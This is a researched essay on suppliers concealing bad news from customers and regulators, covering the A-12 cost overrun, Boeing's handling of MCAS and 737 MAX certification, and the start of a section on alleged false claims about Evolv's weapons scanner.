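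Betti spoke to both companies on April 13. General Dynamics' chief executive said he still believed the contract would finish within its ceiling, and that a separate team from the company had begun checking the program's cost and schedule. He later told the Navy's inquiry that he had thought at the time that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which he believed the contractors could absorb. In Abba's retelling, the chief executive admitted this possible overrun to Betti in April. The Department of Defense Inspector General quotes the inquiry itself, so its version is more likely to be right. If so, General Dynamics was less candid than the usual story suggests.

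McDonnell Douglas maintained that costs would stay within the ceiling. But government auditors later found an estimate dated April 5 in which the company itself projected a cost above the ceiling and a loss.

On April 17 Betti told Cheney the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost risk, but he left out Christle's figure. Nine days later Cheney cut the planned purchase from 858 aircraft to 620, said the A-12 would fly in early 1991, and identified no obstacle to finishing the work under the existing contract.

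The contractors admitted the problem to the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, at almost the same time. Elberfeld said in a written statement that on May 4 they first acknowledged that an overrun was very likely. But in a briefing on May 10 he said that they had acknowledged being "at or over ceiling" on April 25, the day before Cheney's testimony. The discrepancy matters because, if the earlier date is correct, Elberfeld could still have stopped Cheney from misinforming Congress.

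Elberfeld did tell his superiors about the overrun. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who oversaw the program, did not want to pass the news on to Gerald Cann, the Navy's head of acquisition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Calvert explained that if he brought a problem without a solution, Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". Calvert had Elberfeld shrink a proposed briefing to a two-page paper, which they then cut to one page. Finally, Calvert told him not to bring the paper to a meeting with Cann about buying the first six production aircraft. Elberfeld attended the meeting and did not mention the overrun.

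On May 31 the Navy ordered the six aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors formally told the Navy that the first flight would slip, that the airplane would miss some of its specifications, and that development costs would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

This sequence may be as damning for the contractors as it looks, but they had told Elberfeld of the overrun more than three weeks before the order, and Calvert could have made sure Cann knew. The order was not clearly a windfall either, since General Dynamics soon forecast that the six aircraft would also cost more than their fixed price.

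### The Beach inquiry

In July the Navy secretary, Lawrence Garrett, ordered an inquiry into why the program's condition had differed so much from what officials had told Cheney's reviewers. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led it and reported in November. Christle, whose estimate the inquiry vindicated, served on the team and drafted the parts about cost analysis, so the inquiry was not wholly independent of him. The Department of Defense Inspector General still considered its account of events accurate.

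Beach found nothing seriously wrong with the systems for measuring costs. Abba, summarizing the findings, calls the systems at both contractors' plants excellent and says the analysts read the trends correctly, but no manager relied on their reports. Elberfeld had twice replaced a Navy analyst's estimate with a lower one because he expected the contractors to become more efficient. Beach criticized his judgment but accepted that he had "repeatedly and forcefully" warned superiors of major challenges. Beach also concluded that the contractors should have reported the likely overrun during Cheney's review.

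Beach concluded that Cann and Garrett neither knew about the overrun nor had reason to expect one. That is hard to reconcile with an April 18 meeting where Christle gave Cann the $1 billion projection. Christle presented it as an example of an analytical technique, and Cann asked to learn more about the technique.

Garrett removed Elberfeld from the program, forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another. Betti resigned in December, shortly after the inspector general found that he had accepted general assurances, which he had invited, without making anyone show where Christle was wrong.

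### Reasons to want good news

The contractors had an immediate reason to keep their forecast below the ceiling. Beach wrote that their upper management was pressing them to maximize cash flow, which "would create an incentive to be optimistic", since a forecast overrun would reduce the progress payments. Government auditors calculated that the contractors had been overpaid $227 million by July 1990 because they had not used acceptable estimates. McDonnell had left its estimates of April 5 and May 29 out of its payment requests. The auditors referred this to criminal investigators as a potential irregularity, which is not a finding of fraud.

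The companies gained little profit from hiding the overrun. The overpayments were an advance that the Navy later recovered by withholding other payments, and the government estimated its lost interest at about $4.2 million. In the payoff model, a supplier gains little by hiding something that will almost certainly come out. Silence could only delay the news, but a delay was useful to companies that were short of cash, hoped for a recovery, or wanted the A-12 to survive Cheney's review.

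Paying for completed steps created a similar temptation. The Navy paid $1.33 billion for six reviews, including $316 million for one in December 1989. Beach found that the contractors, with the Navy's approval, "fostered the illusion" of having passed milestones when they had only postponed essential work. Neither side had much reason to object, because the contractors got their money and the Navy appeared to be making progress.

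The program office had no profit at stake, but it had to keep winning approval and money from the rest of the Pentagon. Christensen describes program managers as "advocates by necessity" and reports that Beach found officials had suppressed pessimistic estimates to protect the program and its managers' careers. Calvert's reluctance resembles the MUM effect, people's ordinary dislike of delivering bad news, except that Calvert also feared what Cann would do with the news.

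This complicates the idea of a supplier deceiving its customer. Within the Navy, the contractors dealt every day with Elberfeld's office, which wanted the same forecast they did. Cheney, who needed a realistic forecast, was several levels higher. A contractor can please the officials who manage its contract while misleading those who must decide whether to continue it.

The talks about changing the contract gave the contractors reasons both to hide the overrun and to disclose it. An early admission might have drawn attention to their failure while Cheney was still deciding whether to keep the program. But a company that wants a better price eventually has to show that it can't do the work at the old one. On June 27, less than four weeks after disclosing the overrun, the two chief executives asked Garrett to make the government liable for all development costs above the ceiling. In return,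 they offered to waive their existing claims. By then, describing the overrun as more than they could absorb helped their case for relief.

For the quarter that ended in June 1990, General Dynamics told its shareholders it had lost $450 million on the A-12, while McDonnell reported no loss, although the two companies shared the contract equally. McDonnell had cut about $390 million from an earlier estimate of its costs by counting on layoffs and other savings. It also assumed that it would win claims against the Navy that it had not yet submitted. The Department of Defense Inspector General disagreed with both assumptions. Auditors had called McDonnell's finances weak by the industry's standards, so it may have had a stronger reason to avoid showing a loss. A comparison of two companies can't establish that motive, and the Navy already knew of the overrun when they reported to shareholders.

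The evidence that the contractors said less than they knew is better here than it was for Thiokol or United Space Alliance. McDonnell had a written estimate above the ceiling eight days before it assured Betti that the cost would not exceed it, and General Dynamics' chief executive admitted to a doubt that he apparently had not shared. The evidence for why they held back is weaker. Beach identified a financial incentive that would tend to keep forecasts low, but no published memo shows anyone keeping a forecast down to protect the payments. The McDonnell executive who spoke to Betti may not have seen the new estimate.

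### Cancellation and the lawsuit

On January 5, 1991, Garrett argued for a government rescue. Each time Cheney asked what it would cost, officials told him that nobody could be sure. Cheney refused the rescue, and two days later the Navy terminated the contract for default, meaning it blamed the contractors. By then the program office expected development to cost $7.5 billion. The contractors estimated about $5.4 billion, almost exactly what the simple sum would have given them the previous April.

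The Navy had spent almost $2.7 billion and received designs and test data, but no aircraft. It demanded the return of $1.35 billion that it had paid for unfinished work. But the Navy also depended on the companies, so it agreed to wait while they challenged the termination in court. GAO explains that immediate repayment might have weakened one or both of them enough to endanger other essential defense programs.

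The contractors argued that it was the Navy that had withheld information vital to the work. A trial court at first treated the termination as if the Navy had ended the contract for its own convenience, and awarded the companies $1.2 billion. After hearing Abba testify in 2001 about the program's cost and schedule, the judge instead found for the government.

In *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to enforce either side's claim. Courts could not examine the contractors' defense without exposing state secrets, so they could not fairly decide whether the contractors had defaulted. SCOTUSblog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* summarizes the ruling as leaving the parties where they were on the day they filed suit. The companies could therefore keep the $1.35 billion but could not collect the $1.2 billion.

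The parties settled in January 2014, and the Justice Department announced that each company would provide about $200 million in goods or services. General Dynamics gave a credit on a destroyer. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell, supplied three aircraft and a credit for converting an existing contract to a firm fixed price. The government paid nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit filed in ’91 over aircraft settled* (2014). The $400 million total was about 30 percent of the sum in dispute, excluding any interest. The litigation was about who was in default, so it did little to establish when the contractors had known of the overrun.

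### Whether the A-12 was typical

Beach wrote that what happened on the A-12 would happen again unless the Pentagon solved an "abiding cultural problem". Christensen (1994), in *Cost Overrun Optimism*, tested this on 64 completed defense contracts from 1971 to 1991. At each stage of completion, he compared the overrun so far with the final overruns that the contractor and the government's program office predicted. Earlier research had found that an overrun almost never shrinks once a contract is about 15 percent complete, so he called a forecast unrealistically optimistic if it was lower than the overrun to date.

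By that standard, the average forecast was too optimistic from 10 percent completion until the end of the work. The program offices' forecasts were too low, and the contractors' were lower still. The contracts finished 18 percent over budget on average, and the worst was 109 percent over. Christensen chose the contracts by judgment, not at random, so the averages may not hold for defense contracts in general, but the direction of the error is clear.

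He also found the pattern in every group he examined:

| Contracts | Number | Average final overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price | 41 | 20% |
| Cost-reimbursement | 23 | 14% |
| Development | 25 | 21% |
| Production | 39 | 16% |

Low forecasts were not largely confined to fixed-price contracts, which suggests that fear of a loss like the one General Dynamics and McDonnell faced was not the main reason for them. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays for the overrun, so a contractor does not expose itself to that loss by forecasting one. Program offices also forecast too low, although they earn no profit under either type of contract.

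That favors honest optimism but doesn't settle the matter, because contractors and program offices under both types of contract could still lose their program if a realistic forecast led Congress or the Pentagon to cancel it. Christensen's test measures only how far off a forecast was, and both sincere optimists and people who shade their numbers to keep a program alive would forecast too low year after year. Some further influence from money would explain the contractors' extra optimism, though they may also have had more faith in their own plans. Optimism seems to explain much of the general pattern, but it is harder to accept as the whole explanation for the A-12, because McDonnell had a higher estimate and did not use it.

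The Pentagon responded by requiring contractors to explain why they expected their work to improve whenever they submitted a cost estimate below the one implied by their efficiency so far. For the A-12, that implied estimate was $5.4 billion.

Christensen and Templin (2002), in *EAC Evaluation Methods*, looked for signs of change in 240 contracts. Among the 147 that ended before 1992, the average overrun grew from 1.7 percent when the work was one-fifth done to 6.5 percent at the end. Among 52 that began after 1991, it grew from 2.6 to 4.4 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. The two groups' final overruns did not differ significantly. Christensen and Templin suggest that the cancellation of the A-12 may have helped change the culture that Beach described.

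The study's grouping of contracts gives some reason for doubt. The newer contracts had to start after 1991 and be at least 80 percent complete in time for the study, which probably favored short and simple jobs. The 41 contracts already running at the end of 1991 and finished later did much worse, and their average overrun grew from 2 to 13.9 percent.

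## The Boeing 737 MAX, its airline customers and its regulator

NASA and the Navy bought what their contractors made and also judged whether it was good enough. Airlines buy their aircraft, while a separate regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides whether the aircraft are safe and how much training pilots need. Boeing depended on airlines for sales of the 737 MAX, but it owed bad news about the aircraft to the FAA and pilots as well as the airlines.

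Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, kept pushing the nose down because a sensor was giving false readings. Few pilots had known MCAS existed, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to let it omit the software from their manual.

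Boeing employees wrote that cost and training were reasons to describe MCAS as nothing new. This is more direct evidence of a financial motive than investigators found at Thiokol, United Space Alliance or the makers of the A-12. It is less clear that fear of any particular customer motivated them.

### What MCAS did and why training mattered to sales

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on its existing 737 Next Generation (NG) instead of designing a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, explains that the engines were too big to hang in the usual place under the 737's low wings. Boeing therefore mounted them further forward and higher up, which changed how the aircraft handled when it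 met the oncoming air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack. In one required test maneuver, pilots felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. Pilots could overcome MCAS, but only if they recognized the problem in time.

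The FAA grades the training that pilots need to move from one model to another on a scale from A to E. At Level B they can learn the differences from a lecture or a computer course, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was to keep the training for NG pilots to no more than Level B. The course that the FAA eventually approved took about two hours.

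Airlines wanted to avoid simulator training for the MAX because simulators were scarce. In January 2020 Southwest Airlines had nearly 10,000 pilots and three MAX simulators. One three-hour session for each pair of pilots would have kept all three running day and night for about seven months, with no time left for routine training. American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots. Without the simulator requirement, an airline could put its new aircraft into service sooner and assign a pilot to both the older 737 NG and the MAX on the same day.

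### The Southwest contract

Southwest was the first U.S. airline to order the MAX. In their December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the 737 NG and the MAX interchangeably "due to any reason". If the FAA required simulator training or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond 10 hours.

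The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also gives a shorter version, in which Boeing would cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. The two versions differ slightly because pilots who had finished a simulator course might have been able to fly both models interchangeably. But Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, accepted the shorter version at a House hearing in October 2019. Gates, Kamb and Miletich report in *Newly public Boeing documents cite 'catastrophic' 737 scenario* that he acknowledged a rebate of $1 million per aircraft on an order for up to 280.

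Published totals for the rebate differ because Southwest's order grew and because some writers count its options, which are rights to buy more aircraft later. At $1 million each, the sums are:

| Date | Delivered or on firm order | Options | Rebate without options | Rebate with all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 200 | 191 | $200 million | $391 million |
| October 2019 | 280 | 115 | $280 million | $395 million |

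At the time of the hearing, Southwest had 34 of the aircraft and another 246 on firm order. These add up to 280, so that figure is probably not the size of the original order. The "up to $400 million" in CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* includes every option and rounds up. When the FAA settled the training level in August 2016, Boeing's exposure on firm orders was probably closer to $200 million. It would have paid that over several years, as it delivered the aircraft, with any training costs on top.

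That is a lot of money for one training decision, but it did not threaten Boeing. Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 aircraft, at $22 billion, averaged about $96 million each, so the rebate was roughly 1 percent of the announced price. Airlines usually pay less than announced prices, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. Thomas (2020), in *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?*, puts Boeing's net profit at just above $5 billion in the year the MAX first flew. Even the largest total in the table is less than 8 percent of that profit.

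Boeing also had to consider customers other than Southwest. In March 2014 a senior employee objected to new cockpit alerts that might require more training, writing, "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training." The employee expected "very severe consequences" for the program if that proved wrong. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, later told the committee's staff that a higher training level would have meant compensating airlines "in some manner". In July 2014 Boeing announced that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the question.

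The Southwest clause worked like an incentive fee, except that the money depended, unusually, on what was in practice a decision by the FAA. Boeing therefore had a financial stake in its regulator's conclusion, which depended heavily on what Boeing told the FAA.

### Describing MCAS as nothing new

Boeing had reason to worry about MCAS before it decided how to present it. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers noted the danger of a slow response in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents.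 At the time of the October 2019 hearing, the earliest known record of the problem was a June 2018 memo. The later discovery of the 2012 test showed that Boeing had known of the problem for almost six years before the first crash.

One slow pilot does not prove that others would be slow, and Boeing's engineers may have sincerely believed the result was an outlier. Some later evidence suggests they were wrong. A whistleblower described to the Senate Commerce Committee testing three crews in an NG simulator with a similar fault, a stabilizer that moved on its own. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify it. The test suggests that four seconds was optimistic, but not that a delay would necessarily be fatal, since all three crews recovered and the NG has no MCAS.

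In the spring of 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. On May 4 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of unresolved risks. One was keeping the training within 16 hours at Level B, and his concerns included an autopilot change that MCAS required. On May 21 a group of employees logged the name "MCAS" as a problem in a company database. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", they wrote, because it meant changing manuals and training. They proposed dropping the name and treating MCAS as a revision of speed trim, an existing system that also adjusted the stabilizer automatically.

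In a June 7 email summarizing the group's discussion, an employee warned that emphasizing MCAS as "a new function" might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS inside Boeing but to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing employees chose one description of a safety system over another and recorded that they did so partly to avoid cost, training and regulatory scrutiny. This is good evidence that they softened the description and that money was one reason.

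A staff report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, or even from some airlines, though people often claim that Boeing hid it altogether. The report contradicts the committee's own chairman, Peter DeFazio, whom CBS News quotes as telling reporters that Boeing's employees had agreed in 2013 that "they'd never talk about MCAS outside of Boeing". Boeing wrote to the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA, by name and as new, and that the 2013 group had decided to keep the name. The committee replied, fairly, that the dispute was over how Boeing described MCAS, and that Boeing's letter had left out the part of the 2013 discussion about what to tell outsiders.

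The description also had some technical merit, since MCAS was formally part of the speed trim system. No senior manager attended the meeting, and Teal said he never knew of it. The 2013 version of MCAS was much weaker than the one that crashed two aircraft, so the employees may have thought they were sparing everyone paperwork over a minor feature.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore gave it no special attention. A panel of international regulators also blamed the way Boeing had split information about MCAS among separate groups within the FAA, none of which saw all of it.

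### Taking MCAS out of the manual

On March 30, 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther and operate at low speed. Teal later admitted he had not known at the time that MCAS depended on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had found its failure catastrophic.

Hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. He said that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The following January, Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables listing the differences between the two models.

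The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish that anyone had coordinated the redesign with the request, though the timing looks damning. If Forkner did not know what Leverkuhn and Teal had just approved, he gave the FAA outdated information in good faith. Even then, Boeing as a company knew more than it told the FAA. By the time of the hearing, Muilenburg and Boeing's chief engineer for commercial aircraft, John Hamilton, conceded that MCAS had activated within the normal range of flight on both accident flights.

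Muilenburg told the committee that Boeing wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, not to "educate them on the system details". He had a point, because a manual crowded with obscure features is harder to use in an emergency. But the employees who discussed the matter in 2013 mentioned cost and training, not clarity. Boeing also kept to its position after the first crash showed how much the detail mattered. Its bulletin to pilots of November 6, 2018, warned that the stabilizer might push the nose down but did not mention MCAS. Boeing named the system four days later in a message to airlines, after they asked for more information. In January 2019 it was still telling the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were valid.

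The FAA understood why Boeing wanted a low training level. In May 2015 its Seattle office, which assessed training, wrote that manufacturers commonly asked for as little training as possible because of the cost to their customers. The office disagreed with Boeing's plan to do without a simulator and listed six systems on the MAX that might require one, but MCAS was not among them. Boeing satisfied the FAA about all six, and in August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training. The office could question what Boeing showed it, but it had been given little reason to ask about MCAS.

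### The airline that asked for more training

Customers' wishes only partly explain what Boeing told them. Southwest wanted to avoid simulators, but at least one customer considered asking for them until Boeing talked it out of the idea. On June 5, 2017, Forkner complained to a colleague that Lion Air "might need a sim to fly the MAX", perhaps "because of their own stupidity". That night and the next day, he wrote to an airline that was considering simulator sessions for its pilots. He said there was "absolutely no reason" for them and that they would be a burden on its operations. The airline's name is blacked out in the published emails, but the dates suggest it was Lion Air.

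That December Forkner boasted of having talked another foreign airline out of additional training. "I save this company a sick amount of $$$$", he wrote. He was under pressure himself, though his crude messages make it easy to blame everything on him. In 2014 he had written that if Boeing lost Level B the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". In September 2016 Boeing gave his team an award for its work on the training.

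The simulator sessions might not have saved Lion Air flight 610, because instructors who had never heard of MCAS would have had no reason to rehearse its failure. But Boeing's conduct toward the airline is hard to explain as deference to a customer. Boeing was protecting a promise it had made to all its customers, and if one airline had started using simulators, others might have wondered whether they needed them too.

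Boeing also withheld news of a defect from the airlines. A cockpit alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft, because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing drafted a notice to its customers but never sent it. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the software, and by the time of the Lion Air crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. Lion Air's manual, revised that August, still described the alert as working.

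The alert's supplier, Collins Aerospace, knew about the defect and wrongly believed that Boeing had told the airlines. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA both concluded that the missing alert was not a safety problem, which may be why nobody had hurried. Asked why Boeing had said nothing, Hamilton told the committee, "I am not sure why we didn't notify the customers of that." No published record gives money as the reason. Employees may simply have neglected a problem they thought unimportant.

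### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

In **delegated certification**, a manufacturer's own employees make safety findings on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has relied on some form of it for more than 50 years, because it has too few engineers to check everything and the people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. Under the arrangement it adopted in 2005, the FAA authorizes a company to run a unit of these employees, whom Boeing called authorized representatives during the MAX's certification. They had to judge, as the FAA would, whether the design met the rules. Because Boeing paid their salaries, they had much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the firm it inspects.

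The FAA was supposed to delegate routine or low-risk work and keep what was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, 87 percent. Describing MCAS as a small addition to an old system therefore affected who would examine it and how closely.

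Several representatives noticed problems. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, which later caused the crashes. Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second test and did not report it either.

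The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identifies four kinds of episode in which representatives failed to act in the FAA's interest. For example, one representative agreed to the 2013 plan, and another agreed to leave the broken alert unfixed until 2020. The committee concedes that some of these episodes broke no rule. Representatives did not have to report every concern to the FAA, and an engineer whose colleagues have given a plausible answer may honestly consider the matter closed.

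In November 2016, while the MAX was being tested for certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Those figures are high for people whose job was to be independent of their employer's wishes. But the survey measured perceptions, so it can't establish that anyone approved something unsafe, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond.

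By comparison, in a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's own safety employees, 34 percent of respondents gave fear of retribution as one reason that employees do not report safety issues. The questions differed, so the two percentages do not measure the same thing, but fear of speaking up seems to have been at least as common among FAA employees, who did not work for Boeing. The NASA engineers who held back their doubts about Columbia also had no contract to lose.

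The clearest documented case of improper influence came after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" an FAA simulator test of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. At least one FAA test pilot appeared to have been complicit. Boeing had been wrong about pilots' reaction times before, and by then nobody could have thought the question unimportant. But the case is evidence that Boeing influenced the regulator's own test, not that it pressed one of its employees to change a finding. It is also weak evidence about Southwest's rebate, because getting a grounded fleet back into service was worth far more.

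### Whether the rebate changed what Boeing said

Muilenburg told the hearing, "We don't make training decisions based on economics", according to Gates and colleagues. This is hard to accept as a general statement about Boeing. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a computed measure of airspeed as a check on the sensors, a feature that Boeing's 787 already had. Managers refused because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The goal of avoiding simulator training was therefore affecting the design of the aircraft, and cost was one of the reasons for that goal.

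Leverkuhn and Teal gave the better answer that the goal was about safety, because a pilot who flies an NG and a MAX on the same day should not have to remember which one it is. Both also said they had not helped negotiate the Southwest contract and had been largely unaware of it. If so, the clause itself cannot have influenced the program's two most senior people much. But Teal's memory was imperfect. He told investigators he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B training, although he had listed it in connection with that risk in May 2013.

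Thomas attacks the House report more broadly as flawed and reliant on newspaper articles by reporters who did not understand aviation. He points out that Boeing was making record profits and spent five years on the MAX, longer than on the original 747, so it was not short of money or time. He is right that Boeing was not desperate, but a profitable company can still worry about losing orders to a rival, and the most important evidence about MCAS comes from Boeing's own emails and database rather than newspapers. Thomas also blames Congress for delegation, because it kept cutting the FAA's funding, and notes that the FAA certified several other Boeing aircraft under the same system without a fatal accident. This suggests that delegation alone did not cause the crashes. It may work well until a company has a strong reason to play down something new.

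The House report was also partisan in origin, since Republican staff took no part in it. That makes it worth checking the report's characterizations against its documents, as with DeFazio's remark about the 2013 meeting, but casts little doubt on the documents themselves. Roger Wicker, a Republican, chaired the Senate committee that criticized Boeing's influence over the later test.

No published document shows that the employees who discussed MCAS in 2013 had the Southwest rebate in mind. They wrote of costs to airlines in general, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one usually made about Southwest. Boeing had promised cheap training to the whole market, and that promise influenced their wording. The Southwest clause is the best measure of what the promise was worth to one buyer. Boeing would probably have made the same promise without the clause, since every airline with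 a fleet of older 737s had reason to want cheap training.

Boeing gave up the promise in January 2020, when it recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot before the grounded aircraft returned to service.

### Reform and prosecution

On December 27, 2020, Congress enacted the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots, including how those systems can fail. Under the old rules, Boeing could say that it did not have to share the results of its 2012 test. The act also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees act on its behalf and forbids their managers to interfere with that work. The Senate Commerce Committee had pressed for stronger protection of whistleblowers inside the FAA, and the final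 law included parts of its proposal.

The act also called for a panel of outside experts to examine how delegation worked in practice. The panel reported in February 2024, a few weeks after a section of fuselage blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. It found that Boeing had reorganized its representatives so that their managers had fewer chances to retaliate against them, but some chances remained. It also found a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed.

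The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to run its unit of representatives. That September it began letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates again for some new MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. It had taken that task away for the MAX in 2019. Certifying that a finished aircraft matches an approved design is a narrower job than judging the design, so the change does not restore the arrangement under which Boeing's employees reviewed most of the MAX.

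The criminal case began in January 2021, when the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

Prosecutors then charged Forkner, arguing that he had misled the FAA and so cheated the airlines that relied on its decision. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the company had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The acquittal does not undo Boeing's own admission, but it counts against the idea that one dishonest pilot explains the gaps in what the FAA was told.

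After the Alaska Airlines accident, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its agreement, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides reached another deal, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. Families of the victims objected. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he disagreed that dismissal was in the public interest but had no authority to refuse it.

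## AI products sold to schools and hospitals

A school district that buys an AI weapons scanner, or a hospital that buys software to predict infections, mostly has to trust the vendor's description or run its own tests, whereas airlines that bought the 737 MAX could count on a regulator to examine it first. In two well-known cases, buyers learned late how often a product missed what it was supposed to find. The products were Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner made by Evolv Technologies of Massachusetts, and a sepsis-warning model from Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use to keep patient records. Neither vendor depended on a single buyer the way Thiokol depended on NASA.

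### What Evolv claimed

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry. Evolv advertised that visitors would not have to stop, take off their coats or empty their pockets. Ferguson sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, alleging that the company had falsely claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, be faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70 percent.

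The complaint also challenged Evolv's insistence that Express was not a metal detector. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the complaint as calling this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal, and harmless metal can set it off. EFF says Express costs about five times as much as an ordinary metal detector.

Customers choose how sensitive the scanner is, and a higher setting misses fewer knives but stops more students for their laptops. Evolv's two main promises might each have been nearly true at opposite ends of the scale, but a school needed both at the same setting. According to Ferguson, the complaint alleged that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false alarms rose as high as 50 percent at settings that caught more weapons.

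### What Evolv knew about knives

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. The 25-page report Evolv released in 2022 showed the scanner doing fairly well. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 52-page version that Evolv kept from the public. In that version, Express detected most guns but only 58 percent of knives, and it missed two very small handguns on two attempts. The longer report came out in the fall of 2022 only because someone mistakenly released it to IPVM, which researches security products.

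Evolv had promoted the test as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. If the allegations are true, Evolv knew about the missed knives before it published the shorter report.

That October, someone carried a seven-inch knife past an Express scanner at a school in New York State and stabbed a student with it. Gizmodo reports that the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent. In another case from the complaint, a scanner missed an off-duty police officer's gun.

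In 2023 Evolv offered a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It warned that the setting would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff, and it advised schools to add conveyor belts for harmless items. (The FTC's announcement says that Evolv introduced the setting to reduce false alarms, which is probably a mistake, since greater sensitivity increases them.) Many customers had already signed contracts when Evolv told them about this tradeoff.

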